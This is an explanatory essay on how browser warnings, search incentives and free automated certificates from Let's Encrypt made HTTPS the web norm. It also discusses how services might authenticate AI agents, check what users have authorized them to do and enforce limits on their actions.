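# How browsers and platforms spread security norms by default distrust, and whether the same could work for AI agents

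## What default distrust is, and what authorizing an AI agent means

Default distrust means treating a connection, a program or a request as unsafe unless it carries a required proof. Between about 2014 and 2026, browser makers, operating system makers and app store operators used it to make encrypted web connections, signed software and verified developers normal, with law playing only a part. The same method might apply to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as browsing, buying or calling other software.

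A browser can put pressure on a website faster than a regulator can. The French health site Doctissimo used HTTP, the web's unencrypted protocol, until October 2019, according to *Health data and use of cookies*, a notice of the case from the French data protection regulator, CNIL. *Summary Final Decision Art 60* (2024), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), dates the complaint to June 2020 and the decision to 11 May 2023. CNIL fined the company €280,000 under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, for the missing encryption and several other breaches, including its handling of health data. By then the site had been using encryption for more than three years. In October 2026, DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues announced in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that Google's Chrome browser now asks all users for permission before it makes an insecure connection. This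 warning requires no complaint or investigation, and a site without encryption can start losing visitors the same day.

### Signatures, certificates and HTTPS

The proof that a browser looks for rests on digital signatures. A signer holds two mathematically linked keys, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it can give to anyone. To sign a message, its software computes a hash, a short string that serves as a fingerprint of the message, and encrypts the hash with the private key. Anyone with the public key can recover that hash and compare it with a fresh hash of the message as it arrived. If somebody has changed the message on the way, the two will differ, as CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, explains. (Some modern schemes do the calculation differently, to the same effect.)

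A signature shows that the holder of a particular private key signed the message, but not who that holder is. A certificate identifies the holder by binding a public key to a name, such as a domain or a software publisher, in a signed file. Certificate authorities (CAs) check applicants and sign these files. For a "domain-validated" certificate, the applicant proves only that it controls the domain, according to the *Glossary* of Let's Encrypt, a CA. Let's Encrypt's *How It Works* describes how software on the applicant's server can do this automatically. A fraudster who registers a misspelt version of a bank's address can therefore get a valid certificate for the misspelt address.

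When a browser connects to a site over HTTPS, the encrypted form of HTTP, the site presents its certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. The browser checks that the certificate names the site in the address bar, has not expired, and has signatures that trace back to an authority on a trusted list. If the certificate passes, the browser and site agree on fresh keys and encrypt what follows, so an eavesdropper on a café network cannot read the page or alter it unnoticed.

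Browser and operating system makers each decide which certificate authorities to trust through their own root programs, and their users see warnings when a certificate comes from anywhere else. For example, according to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), Chrome will show a full-page warning from 15 March 2027 on sites whose certificates depend on one older type of authority key. Code signing applies the same method to programs, so a computer can check who published a program and whether anyone has altered it since.

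### Authentication and authorization

HTTPS certificates provide authentication, which NIST, the US standards institute, defines as verifying the identity of a user, process or device. NIST defines authorization separately, as a right or permission to use a resource. A bank clerk authenticates a woman by checking her passport. To withdraw money from her father's account, she also needs authorization, such as a power of attorney that allows withdrawals.

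A website's certificate shows which site is at the other end of the connection, and a code signature shows who published a program. Neither shows that a particular person has agreed to a particular action. A service that required AI agents to prove they were authorized would therefore require more of them than browsers have required of websites.

### Why security norms spread slowly

*Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) models users who adopt a security technology only when its benefit to them exceeds its cost. The benefit grows as others adopt, so early adopters bear the full cost for very little benefit. Everyone may therefore wait, although many would gain if they all adopted it together.

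Websites had to pay for HTTPS, but much of the benefit went to visitors, whose data no longer crossed the network in the open. In 2006 a certificate cost between $20 and almost $1,000, and sites also had to install it and handle the extra computing. Installation was still a problem in 2017, when Krombholz, Mayer and colleagues reported experiments with 28 knowledgeable participants in *I Have No Idea What I'm Doing* and judged the process far too complex even for proficient people. Visa and Mastercard required online merchants to use HTTPS, and it became common among merchants and financial institutions but did not spread much further. Ozment and Schechter cite fewer than 300,000 server certificates at a time when .com alone had 40 million registered names.

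They also describe a problem specific to proofs of identity. While only some honest senders supply proof, a receiver cannot tell whether a message without it is forged or comes from an honest sender who has not yet adopted the system. Accepting such messages loses the main benefit of the proof, but rejecting them cuts off honest people. They argue that receivers will therefore begin to insist on proof only when the benefit of authentication outweighs the harm of ignoring everyone who has not adopted it.

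### Two conditions, as an illustration

Two conditions capture most of this in simplified form. They are an illustration only, with imaginary sums. The adopter, here a website, complies when its own benefit plus the expected penalty exceeds its cost:

b + (s × P) > c

In this formula, b is the adopter's own benefit, c is its cost, P is what it would lose if all its visitors met the penalty, and s is the share of its traffic that the enforcer controls. Suppose HTTPS costs a small shop $500 a year and brings in $100 of extra business, and a warning in front of every visitor would cost it $2,000 a year in sales. If a browser with 10% of the shop's traffic shows the warning, the shop would lose $200 in sales. Adopting HTTPS would avoid that loss and bring in the extra $100, for a total of $300, which is less than the cost, so the shop does nothing. With a browser that has 60% of the traffic,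 the avoided loss is $1,200 and the total is $1,300, so the shop complies. The break-even share is 20%. Lowering the cost can have the same effect as raising the share. If free certificates bring the cost down to $150, the smaller browser's warning is enough.

The formula also covers a fine if s is replaced by the yearly chance that the regulator acts. A regulator that could fine the shop $50,000, but has only one chance in a thousand of reaching it in a given year, adds an expected penalty of $50 a year, so the shop still does nothing.

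An enforcer, for its part, acts when the gain in safety, G, outweighs the breakage its own users suffer, B:

G > B

Breakage means legitimate use that stops working, or becomes a nuisance, when the requirement takes effect. Suppose a browser's users open a billion pages a month, warnings about unencrypted sites would spare them $1 million in harm over that month, and each warning on a harmless page costs a user one cent in time and annoyance. If 40% of visits go to harmless unencrypted sites, the warnings cost users $4 million, which is more than they save, so the browser maker doesn't introduce them. Once that share falls to 5%, the cost is $500,000 and the browser maker introduces them.

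The example is too simple because it keeps the safety gain fixed as adoption rises, but there is reason to expect the gain to fall more slowly than the breakage. In *HTTPS by default*, Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025), members of Chrome's security team, point out that an attacker needs only one insecure page visit. Their reasoning closely follows the enforcer's condition. They write that warning on every HTTP page would be "quite disruptive", and that only the high level of HTTPS adoption made stronger measures possible. In their trial of a milder version, which does not repeat warnings for sites a person visits regularly, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week.

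The two conditions also interact. A mild penalty brings in the sites that can comply easily, which reduces breakage and lets the enforcer impose a harsher penalty. Chrome's developers had a sequence like this in mind from the start. Chromium's original proposal, *Marking HTTP As Non-Secure*, suggested for discussion that browsers might mark unencrypted pages as dubious once secure pages made up more than 65% of use, mark them as non-secure above 75%, and stop marking secure pages above 85%.

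The enforcer's condition leaves out the burden of compliance on sites. It counts sites that never manage to comply only to the extent that the browser's own users miss them.

### What a service could ask of an agent

Suppose that Dana tells an AI assistant to buy a train ticket to Boston for Friday, for at most $100. Dana is the user, and the company that runs the assistant is its operator. Her instruction is a delegation, a grant of limited authority. A railway whose website receives the assistant's request could ask four questions about it:

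1. Who operates the agent? The operator could sign each request with its private key, and the railway could check the signature.
2. Whom does the agent act for? The request could carry a credential that names both Dana and the agent, so that the railway's records keep the two apart.
3. What did that person allow? In this case, one ticket to Boston, on Friday, for no more than $100, with an expiry date and a way for Dana to cancel the permission.
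4. Does this action fall within it? A $94 fare does. The same fare with a $12 seat reservation does not, and neither does a second ticket at $40.

Authentication identifies the agent's operator and the customer it acts for. A railway that checked only this could still sell the agent a $600 first-class seat that the customer hadn't authorized it to buy.

The list is close to what researchers have proposed. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, want third parties to be able to verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that it has the permissions its actions need. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for senior managers, adds the question of how to stop the agent, inspect what happened and put things right.

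Checking the limit at the railway guards against the assistant failing to follow its own instructions. South and colleagues give the example of booking a flight. If a user gives the agent a card number and tells it to keep to a budget, the budget holds only as long as the AI system behaves reliably and nobody manages to manipulate it. South and colleagues would rather have the agent buy from booking services that store the card securely and where explicit spending limits can apply. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, also leaves services to enforce the limits, while records of identity and delegation support the decision.

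Even a cooperative agent leaves some problems open. Dana did not say whether the $100 includes booking fees, or whether a non-refundable ticket will do. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, an online identity standards body, observes that a click on a button is a clear grant of intent, whereas an agent has to interpret its instructions before anyone can state their limits. The railway can check a purchase against the recorded permission, but not whether that record matches what Dana meant. Limits can also span several services. If the agent bought a $60 ticket from each of two railways, neither would notice that it had spent more than $100 unless somebody kept a running total.

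Current practice falls well short of this. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a finding that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities. Another 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are passwords for software. A shared key does not show which agent is using it. Otsuka and colleagues also found no technical standard that covers a delegation from beginning to end.

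### Agents that look like their users

The four questions apply only when an agent identifies itself, which it can often avoid doing. When Dana logs in to the railway's site, the site gives her browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with each later request to keep her logged in. An assistant that reads pages and presses buttons inside her browser sends the same cookie from the same device. The railway receives no operator's signature or other sign that an agent is involved, and it cannot see the $100 limit, which exists only in Dana's conversation with the assistant. It therefore treats the assistant's requests as Dana's own and allows anything her account permits, including buying the $600 seat or cancelling next week's trip.

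South calls this impersonation, as opposed to delegation, and considers it nearly impossible to tell such an agent's actions from the user's. Loosemore writes that bot-detection tools may sometimes infer from behaviour that software is clicking, but they cannot reliably establish whether the customer authorized it. Loosemore advises treating a valid login session as evidence that someone controls the account, not as proof that a human performed the action.

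The comparison with web encryption is weaker here. A browser can always tell whether a site has presented a valid certificate, and any public site can get one, but human customers carry no proof of delegation and have no reason to. A request without proof may therefore come from an undeclared agent or from Dana herself. Ozment and Schechter described the same ambiguity, but in this case it will not go away with time, because Dana will still have no reason to carry proof. If 30 of the railway's 1,000 daily buyers were agents, a rule that refused every purchase without proof would turn away 970 people. That much breakage would fail the enforcer's condition under almost any estimate of the safety gain.

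The adopter's condition is also harder to meet if services cannot tell when proof is missing, because an operator that omits it then faces an expected penalty near zero, however large a share of the web demands it. Operators will then declare their agents only where doing so brings a separate benefit, such as entry to sites that block unknown software.

A service can still restrict the action itself, whoever takes it. Loosemore recommends spending caps, a fresh confirmation before consequential steps, receipts and a way to undo mistakes. Payment permissions with a fixed ceiling are a similar restriction. A confirmation helps only if it reaches Dana somewhere the agent cannot approve it for her. South describes an existing standard that lets an agent pause while the user approves a request on a separate trusted device. Such checks also slow down human customers, and South expects people who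 receive too many to start approving by reflex.

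## How browsers made encrypted connections the norm

HTTPS carried roughly 30–45% of page loads in Chrome in 2015 and 95–99% by about 2020, according to Thompson and colleagues. During that rise, browser makers went from offering small rewards for encryption to labelling pages that lacked it. In 2026 Chrome began to stop people before such a page loads. Its developers usually waited for adoption to rise before taking a harsher step. That kept breakage low, but it makes it hard to tell how much of the rise the developers caused.

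### Rewards first, 2014 to 2016

Until about 2014, websites commonly encrypted only their log-ins (The Register, 2014). In August of that year, Google gave them an incentive to encrypt more by ranking HTTPS pages slightly higher in its search results. The signal affected fewer than 1% of queries and carried less weight than the quality of a page's content, according to Google's *HTTPS as a ranking signal* (2014), which added that Google might strengthen it once site owners had had time to switch. For a typical small site, this added very little to the benefit in the adopter's condition. The prospect of a stronger signal may have mattered more than the signal itself.

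Browsers next rewarded encrypted sites with speed. HTTP/2, a version of the web's protocol published in May 2015, lets a browser fetch many parts of a page at once over a single connection. The standard allows unencrypted use, but Chrome, Firefox and the other major browsers supported it only over encrypted connections, so site owners who wanted the faster protocol had to adopt HTTPS first. Pairing the two also weakened the old complaint that encryption slows a site down.

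Browser makers also limited some new features to encrypted pages. Service workers, which are scripts that let a site work offline, required HTTPS from their introduction in Chrome in 2015. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, announced in April 2015 that it would phase out unencrypted HTTP, and in January 2018 it made encryption a condition for all new web features. Withholding a new feature causes browser makers little trouble because no existing page depends on it. Removing an existing feature is harsher on sites. When Chrome 50 stopped giving visitors' locations to unencrypted pages in April 2016, store finders and maps on those pages lost a function they already used.

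### The "Not secure" labels

Until 2017, Chrome showed a neutral icon beside the address of an HTTP page. It then began to label these pages, following a plan that Emily Schechter (2016) set out in *Moving Towards a More Secure Web*. More than half of desktop page loads already used HTTPS when she published the plan. (She was a product manager at Chrome and is not the Schechter who co-wrote the 2006 adoption model.)

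In January 2017, Chrome 56 began showing "Not secure" in the address bar of HTTP pages with password or card fields. In October 2017, Chrome 62 extended the label to any HTTP page where a person typed something, and to all HTTP pages in Incognito, Chrome's private browsing mode. Chrome 68 extended it to every HTTP page in July 2018.

The table shows adoption alongside these steps. The figures up to October 2017 come from HotHardware's *Google Boasts 66 Percent Of All Chrome Traffic On Windows Now Protected*, and the later ones come from Google's *A secure web is here to stay* (2018) and *A milestone for Chrome security*.

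| | Autumn 2016: plan announced | October 2017: label extended | February 2018: full label announced | July 2018: full label in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome traffic on Android over HTTPS | 42% | 64% | over 68% | 76% |
| Chrome traffic on ChromeOS over HTTPS | 67% | over 75% | over 78% | 85% |
| Top 100 sites that use HTTPS by default | 37 | 71 | 81 | 83 |

The full label arrived when HTTPS use was close to the 75% threshold in Chromium's original proposal. Large sites mostly switched to HTTPS before then. The number of top sites using HTTPS by default rose by 46 between autumn 2016 and July 2018, with 34 of that increase coming in the first year.

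Firefox followed a similar path. In January 2017, Firefox 51 showed a struck-through lock on HTTP pages that asked for a password, and two months later Firefox 52 added a message beneath the password box. Firefox did not mark all HTTP pages until version 70, in October 2019.

### Why the labels came slowly

Schechter summarises findings that people do not read a missing "secure" icon as a warning, and that they stop noticing warnings that appear too often. The developers therefore had reason both to warn users explicitly about unencrypted sites and to limit how often they did so.

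In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (2007), Ozment, Schechter and two colleagues removed the signs of HTTPS from a bank's log-in page, and no participant withheld a password because of it. Showing a lock on secure pages therefore does little to protect someone on an insecure one, so browsers have to mark insecure pages.

Browsers also had a reason to limit their warnings, which users sometimes ignored. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt reported how people responded to more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malware and phishing, but through 70% of Chrome's warnings about faulty certificates, which usually have a harmless cause. In Firefox, they clicked through about a third of the certificate warnings. One possible reason for the difference is that Firefox could remember a user's exceptions,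 while Chrome at that time repeated the warning.

If browsers warned about every HTTP page, someone who opens 100 pages a day would see 50 warnings when half of all pages use HTTP, but only two when 2% do. Frequent warnings, nearly always with no attacker present, would teach people to click through. Chrome's developers therefore started with password and card pages, where an eavesdropper could do the most harm and the warning would appear least often, and extended it to more pages as HTTP became rarer.

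This approach depends on good measurements. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) combined usage data from Chrome and Firefox with surveys of which websites supported HTTPS. The share of page loads using HTTPS indicates how often a warning would interrupt people, and it depends mostly on busy sites. Surveys that count every site equally, regardless of traffic, show how many owners still have to adopt HTTPS. Chrome's developers justified their steps mainly with page loads and the behaviour of the top 100 sites, so thousands of small sites could remain on HTTP without delaying the next warning.

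### The lock goes and upgrades become automatic

Once encryption was common, Chrome's developers began removing the indicators that marked it. A blog post from Cloudflare, whose network delivers other companies' websites, explains that browsers once showed no indicator for unencrypted connections because these were normal, and that HTTPS needs none once it becomes normal. Chrome dropped the word "Secure" in September 2018, and in October began turning the "Not secure" label red when someone typed into an HTTP page.

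Chrome 117 replaced the lock icon in September 2023 with a pair of sliders that opens the site's settings. Many people had taken the lock to mean that a site was trustworthy, although fraudsters can get certificates too. In a 2021 study by Google, only 11% of participants understood precisely what the lock meant.

Browsers also began trying HTTPS by default. Chrome started doing this in April 2021 for addresses typed without a prefix, and in 2023 Google extended it to links that specified HTTP. If the encrypted attempt fails, the browser falls back to HTTP. Firefox adopted the same default in March 2025. These upgrades almost never break a site, but they put no pressure on sites that lack HTTPS to add it. They also don't stop a determined attacker, who can trigger the fallback by blocking the encrypted attempt.

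Closing that gap requires warning people before the browser falls back to HTTP. Firefox added an optional warning in November 2020, and Thompson and colleagues date Chrome's version, "Always Use Secure Connections", to 2022. In August 2023, Google was planning to extend the Chrome warning gradually (9to5Google, 2023). It would soon be on by default in Incognito, and Google was considering it for sites that a person usually visited over HTTPS and for people who rarely used HTTP. Warnings would be rare in all these cases, so people would be more likely to take them seriously.

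### Asking before an insecure connection

The HTTPS share stopped rising at around 95–99% in 2020. In October 2025, Thompson and colleagues explained why Google would nonetheless turn the warning on by default for everyone. Many of the remaining insecure page loads were invisible to users. Someone types an address, the browser connects over HTTP, and the site immediately redirects it to an encrypted page, so the address bar never shows "Not secure". But an attacker on the network could have answered the first request with their own page. DeBlasio and colleagues add that even a visible label appears only after the connection has exposed the user's data.

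Much of the remaining HTTP traffic went to private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router at 192.168.0.1. Excluding these sites raises the HTTPS share from 84% to nearly 97% on Linux, from 95% to 98% on Windows, and to over 99% on Android and Mac. Thousands of networks use the same private address, so it has no single owner for a certificate authority to check. An attacker also has to be on the local network to interfere with these connections. Google therefore exempted private addresses from the default warning, which avoided many interruptions with little loss of safety.

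Google tested the public-sites version of the warning on a small percentage of Chrome 141 users. The median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and the user at the ninety-fifth percentile saw fewer than three. To avoid repeated warnings, Chrome stores a user's decision to proceed for 15 days and renews it at each visit, according to Chromium's *Adapting your website for Chrome's “Ask-before-HTTP” warning*. Users can also turn the setting off, and companies can exempt particular sites for their staff.

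The team also approached the companies responsible for the most HTTP page loads. Thompson and colleagues write that the switch to HTTPS was not especially hard for many of them and had not received attention. Some used HTTP only for a redirect.

Google had planned to begin the rollout in April 2026, in Chrome 147, with the more than one billion people who use Enhanced Safe Browsing. By March, Google's *Chrome Enterprise and Education release notes* (2026) listed that stage for Chrome 150 instead. The notes also describe a milder warning on desktop computers, which appears in a dialog rather than filling the page, though the page still does not load until the user agrees.

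Chrome 154 made warnings before HTTP connections the default for everyone, as planned. Google released that version on 22 September 2026 instead of in October because Chrome had just moved to a two-week release cycle. The Japanese software news site 窓の杜 reported the release in *「Google Chrome 154」が公開、HTTP接続時に警告する「Ask before HTTP」が既定有効に* (2026). Google announced on 21 October that it had rolled the change out.

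Early figures match the trial. *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that nearly 95% of desktop users see no warning in a given week, that fewer than 1% see three or more, and that warnings are even rarer on phones. These figures don't measure how many sites have switched to HTTPS in response. Google says Chrome is the first browser to show such warnings by default. Safari, Firefox and Edge offer similar ones as an option.

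Google is giving site owners much less time to meet its next requirement. It announced the March 2027 warning about older authority keys on 3 December 2026, just over 14 weeks ahead, as part of a move to cryptography that can withstand quantum computers. The "Not secure" label took 22 months to go from plan to full effect. Site owners have less to do this time, since an affected site already has HTTPS and needs only a replacement certificate.

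### How much of the rise the browsers caused

The most direct evidence comes from Chrome's first label, which marked HTTP pages with password or card forms. In the three months after it was introduced, the share of desktop page loads that went to such pages fell by 23% (Schechter, 2017, *Next Steps Toward More Connection Security*).

Some of that fall would have happened anyway. On Mac computers, HTTP's share of all Chrome traffic dropped from 40% to just under 25% in the year to October 2017. At a steady rate, that is a fall of about 11% every three months, roughly half of what Schechter reports. The comparison is crude, because the general trend may already include some effect of the labels, and pages with passwords may already have been moving to HTTPS faster than others. A site could also escape the label by moving its log-in form to a separate secure page and leaving the rest on HTTP.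 Still, the label seems to have sped up a decline that was already strong.

The migration to encrypted connections also influenced the labels. When Google announced the full label in 2018, it cited the rate at which sites were migrating and expected the balance to have "tipped" far enough by July, according to iTnews' *Chrome will mark all HTTP sites 'not secure' from July*. A rise in adoption around each new warning is therefore weak evidence that the warning caused it.

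A rival explanation for the rise in encrypted connections is the June 2013 disclosure of mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Some large services did adopt default encryption around that time. Netimperative dates Facebook's switch to July 2013 and Yahoo's to March 2014, though Facebook had begun switching in North America in November 2012. The disclosures probably also had some of their effect through the browsers, by strengthening browser makers' resolve. They cannot account for the whole rise, because more than three years later only 37 of the top 100 sites used HTTPS by default.

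Law explains less of the spread of HTTPS than browsers do. In June 2015 the US government ordered federal agencies to put all their public websites on HTTPS by the end of 2016. The order set an example and gave officials a deadline, but it applied to only a small part of the web and to nobody abroad. In Japan, the HTTPS share in Chrome on Windows rose from 31% to 55% in the year to October 2017, according to HotHardware.

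Hosting companies and content networks are a stronger rival explanation for the spread of HTTPS, because they could switch sites to it without the owners having to decide anything. In September 2014, Cloudflare turned on HTTPS for about two million sites on its free plan. Visitors weren't forced to use it, so it encrypted fewer page loads than one might expect from the number of sites. In April 2016, the blog host WordPress.com went further by giving HTTPS to more than a million sites with their own domain names and redirecting visitors to the encrypted versions. Free certificates, which became widely available in the same period, made such moves affordable.

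These companies made HTTPS cheaper and easier to adopt while browsers increasingly penalized sites that went without it, and a site owner who switched in 2017 faced both changes at once. Google contributed to both. When it announced the full label in July 2018, it also advertised automatic HTTPS on its hosting service and its sponsorship of Let's Encrypt. The browsers' pressure may also have encouraged hosts to act, since customers whose sites were labeled "Not secure" would have complained to them. No one ran an experiment to separate these effects, such as showing the label in only some countries.

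Browser pressure most plausibly sped up a change that other forces had started and cheap certificates had made possible. Chrome labelled every HTTP page from July 2018, yet the HTTPS share hardly moved after 2020, so the label did little to persuade the remaining site owners to switch. The 2026 prompt is a better test because adoption has been flat for five years. A clear fall in HTTP use after September 2026 would be easier to attribute to the browser, although Google's direct approaches to large companies would also explain part of it.

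### Old and small sites

Many site owners saw no reason to encrypt pages that anyone may read. When the ranking signal was introduced, some told Google that they ran "just a content site", such as a blog. According to Search Engine Watch, Google analyst John Mueller replied that HTTPS also protects the integrity of a page, meaning that nobody can alter it on the way to the reader. An attack in 2015 showed why this matters for public pages. Attackers in China altered unencrypted scripts from the search company Baidu in transit, which made the browsers of people reading ordinary websites flood the software site GitHub with traffic.

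Some site owners can switch to HTTPS but see no point in it. Dave Winer, a pioneer of blogging software, raised the harder case of old pages that nobody maintains. These make up much of the web, and Winer objected that a company had no right to make them look dangerous. A free certificate does not help if the owner has died or lost the password. Organisations with staff also have neglected sites. Digital Matters' *The Chrome HTTP Warning Is Now On for Everyone* (2026) lists old campaign sites, event subdomains and redirects among the places where visitors may now see Chrome's warning.

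Encryption can also stop some people from loading websites. In 2018, the web designer Eric Meyer described a school in rural Uganda with a slow and expensive satellite connection. Schools like it had relied on a local server that saved copies of pages and sent them to the next pupil who asked. HTTPS prevents this because the browser cannot distinguish a helpful copy from a forged one. Every pupil's request then has to travel over the satellite link, and some pages never load. Counts of the warnings people see do not include these failures.

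Chrome's developers have softened the effect on old sites. The prompt blocks nothing permanently, and a reader can still reach a 1998 fan page with one click. It is uncertain how long this option will last. DeBlasio and colleagues write that all web traffic should use HTTPS, and Thompson and colleagues hope that wider adoption will allow stronger protections against HTTP.

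## How Let's Encrypt made certificates free and automatic

A "Not secure" label is a fair penalty only if the site's owner can remove it at a reasonable cost. In mid-2015, the five largest certificate authorities charged an average of $178 a year for a certificate that covered one domain. Let's Encrypt opened to the public that December and charged nothing. It also automated work that site owners had done by hand, which may have mattered more than the price.

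### Getting a certificate before Let's Encrypt

*Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019), written mostly by the authority's founders, reports prices between $69 and $399 for the same basic product. Browsers treated all domain-validated certificates alike, but sellers bundled them with warranties and security scans that made offers hard to compare. One authority, StartCom, had given certificates away for non-commercial use since 2011. But it charged to revoke them, or declare them invalid before they expired, which caused trouble when the Heartbleed bug forced many sites to revoke their certificates at once.

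The owner also had to do everything by hand. They generated a key pair with obscure commands, pasted a request into the authority's web page, and proved control of the domain, for example by answering an email. After a wait that could last days, they downloaded the certificate and worked out how to install it. *Automatic Certificate Management Environment (ACME)* (Barnes, Hoffman-Andrews and colleagues, 2019) reports that webmasters in informal tests often needed one to three hours.

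The owner had to do it again a year or so later. Aas and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which owners let about 20% of certificates lapse before renewing them, which can trigger browser warnings. Owners had set up about another 13% so badly that some visitors could not reach the site.

Under these conditions, warnings alone would have left a site's budget to determine whether it got a certificate. Even at the lowest of these prices, a choir whose website brings in no money would have had to pay $69 and spend an evening every year to remove a label that lost it no sales. In the adopter's condition, the choir's benefit and penalty are both close to zero but its cost is not, so it would have kept the label.

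Many site owners could not have adopted HTTPS at any price without moving to another host. Companies that host many small sites on shared servers often offered no way to turn on HTTPS, or told customers to upload their own certificates. The hosts could hardly buy certificates for everyone. At $69 each, certificates for a million sites would have cost $69 million a year before any discount.

### One certificate, step by step

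Let's Encrypt replaced the manual process with ACME, a protocol through which software on a web server requests a certificate from an authority. Suppose that the owner of example.org installs Certbot, an ACME program from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. The program then goes through these steps:

1. **Account key.** It generates a key pair and registers the public key with the authority. It signs all its later messages with the private key, so the authority can tell that they come from the same account.
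2. **Order.** It asks for a certificate for example.org and www.example.org. The authority replies that it must prove control of both names.
3. **Challenge.** For each name, the authority sends a long random string, called a token.
4. **Proof of control.** The program joins the token to a fingerprint of its account key and puts the result in a file at an agreed place on the site. The authority fetches the file and compares it with what it expects.
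5. **Issuance.** The program sends a public key for the website itself, which is separate from the account key. The authority signs a certificate that binds this key to the two names, and the program downloads and installs it.
6. **Renewal.** Some weeks before the certificate expires, the program places a new order. ACME has no separate procedure for renewals.

The fingerprint in step 4 ties the proof to one account. An impostor can order a certificate for example.org, but they would receive a different token and would have to place a file with their own fingerprint on a server they do not control.

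In 2015, two of the founders noticed that some shared servers answer an HTTPS request for one customer's site with a page from another's. The second customer could have used this to get a certificate for the first customer's domain, so Let's Encrypt now begins its check of domain control over plain HTTP. Owners can also prove control by adding a record to the DNS, the internet's directory of domain names. In the 90 days before 22 September 2019, 86% of successful checks used a file and 13% used the DNS.

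An attacker who can divert traffic between the authority and the site can still pass the check. Encryption cannot prevent this, because a site applying for its first certificate has no trusted key yet. Let's Encrypt instead checks from several points on the internet at once and requires most of the checks to succeed. It planned to increase the number of points from five to seven on 10 November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Let's Encrypt to Cut Certificate Lifetimes to 64 Days From February 2027* (2026).

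### Fraudsters get certificates too

Fraudsters pass the check because they do control the misspelt addresses they register. By some measures, more than half of phishing sites used HTTPS by 2018, many with certificates from Let's Encrypt. Aas and colleagues say this is probably the most frequent complaint about the service.

For a time, Let's Encrypt looked up each domain in Google's Safe Browsing list of dangerous sites before issuing a certificate. Aas and colleagues explain why it stopped. A certificate authority checks a site only briefly, when it issues a certificate, and the site's content can change at any time. The authority can only refuse or revoke the certificate for a whole domain, so a news site could lose HTTPS because of one malicious advertisement on one page. Browsers can check pages as people load them and block a single page.

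This division of labour makes sense for the web because browsers block dangerous pages. Charging for certificates would have deterred few fraudsters, since one successful fraud covers a $69 fee many times over. Some authorities also check a company's registration documents before selling it certain certificates. Browsers marked these certificates with special indicators, but research found that visitors did not notice the difference, and by 2019 the makers of Chrome, Firefox and Safari had removed the indicators or were about to.

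The complaint identifies a real limit. A certificate gives a browser a reliable name to put on a blocklist, but a fraudster can soon return under another name because a new domain costs a few dollars and its certificate is free. Identifying a party protects people only if somebody also tracks its behavior and a bad record is hard to shed.

### How browsers came to trust a newcomer

A free certificate is useless if browsers reject it. A new authority can apply to the root programs, but old devices may not receive the updated lists of trusted authorities for years. In May 2013, the founders of Let's Encrypt, who came from Mozilla, EFF and the University of Michigan, set up a non-profit, the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), to run the authority. ISRG first tried to buy a root key that browsers already trusted, at an estimated price of $1 million to $8 million, but none of its offers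 succeeded.

In October 2014 the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), the nonprofit that runs Let's Encrypt, reached an agreement with IdenTrust, an established certificate authority that Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft already trusted. IdenTrust cross-signed Let's Encrypt's issuing certificate, vouching for it with its own signature. A browser could then trace a site's certificate to Let's Encrypt, and from there to IdenTrust, which it already trusted. By August 2018 all the major root programs had accepted ISRG's own root certificate.

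Anyone can now get a certificate from Let's Encrypt, but ISRG's *10 years* (2025) acknowledges that the service could not have launched without help from IdenTrust, an incumbent certificate authority that had no obvious reason to provide it.

Because of the cross-signature, no browser had to change to accept Let's Encrypt certificates. DANE, a rival scheme that lets domain owners publish their keys in the DNS, did need browsers to change. It appeared in 2012, three years before Let's Encrypt opened, but site owners had no reason to use it until browsers checked for it, and browser makers had no reason to check until sites used it. In 2019 no major browser supported DANE and almost no websites had deployed it.

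Mozilla, EFF, Cisco and the content network Akamai provided the initial funding. Mozilla, like Google, helped pay for a way to avoid the warnings its own browser would later show. In 2018 ISRG spent about $3 million, and 83% of its funding came from corporate sponsors. It had 13 full-time staff in May 2019, none of whom approved certificates by hand. It first issued a million certificates in a day in September 2018. At that rate, its projected 2019 budget of $3.3 million works out to less than one cent per certificate.

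### One host, thousands of sites

In Let's Encrypt's logs from December 2018 and January 2019, half of the internet addresses that contacted it were running Certbot, which is popular with people who manage their own servers. Those addresses accounted for 11% of the domain names. cPanel, a control panel that hosting companies install for their customers, ran on 3% of the addresses but accounted for 49% of the names, or about 730 names per address compared with about ten for Certbot. The website builder Squarespace obtained 5.1 million certificates from fewer than 50 addresses.

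A hosting company can do this because it controls the servers, so it can place the file for every customer's domain.

Free certificates mattered most to these companies. Aas and colleagues argue that most hosts would have found it difficult, if not impossible, to get certificates automatically on this scale if they had to pay for each one. Automation also kept Let's Encrypt's costs low enough for it to charge nothing. Earlier authorities had offered free certificates or some automation, but none had combined the two.

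The largest companies that automatically gave certificates to all their customers accounted for 34% of Let's Encrypt's domain names. At cloud companies such as Amazon and Hetzner, however, customers chose from several certificate authorities themselves, and many picked Let's Encrypt, which was free.

### Which sites gained HTTPS

By January 2019 Let's Encrypt had issued 538 million certificates for 223 million domain names. It had more valid certificates in use than all other authorities combined.

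Aas and colleagues also followed about 141,000 sites that stayed among the million most popular from 2015 to 2019. The table gives their counts in thousands.

| Thousands of sites | January 2016 | February 2017 | January 2018 | January 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No HTTPS | 56.3 | 48.5 | 30.1 | 20.4 |
| Certificate from Let's Encrypt | 0.3 | 8.2 | 18.3 | 30.2 |
| Certificate from another authority | 84.9 | 84.8 | 93.0 | 90.9 |

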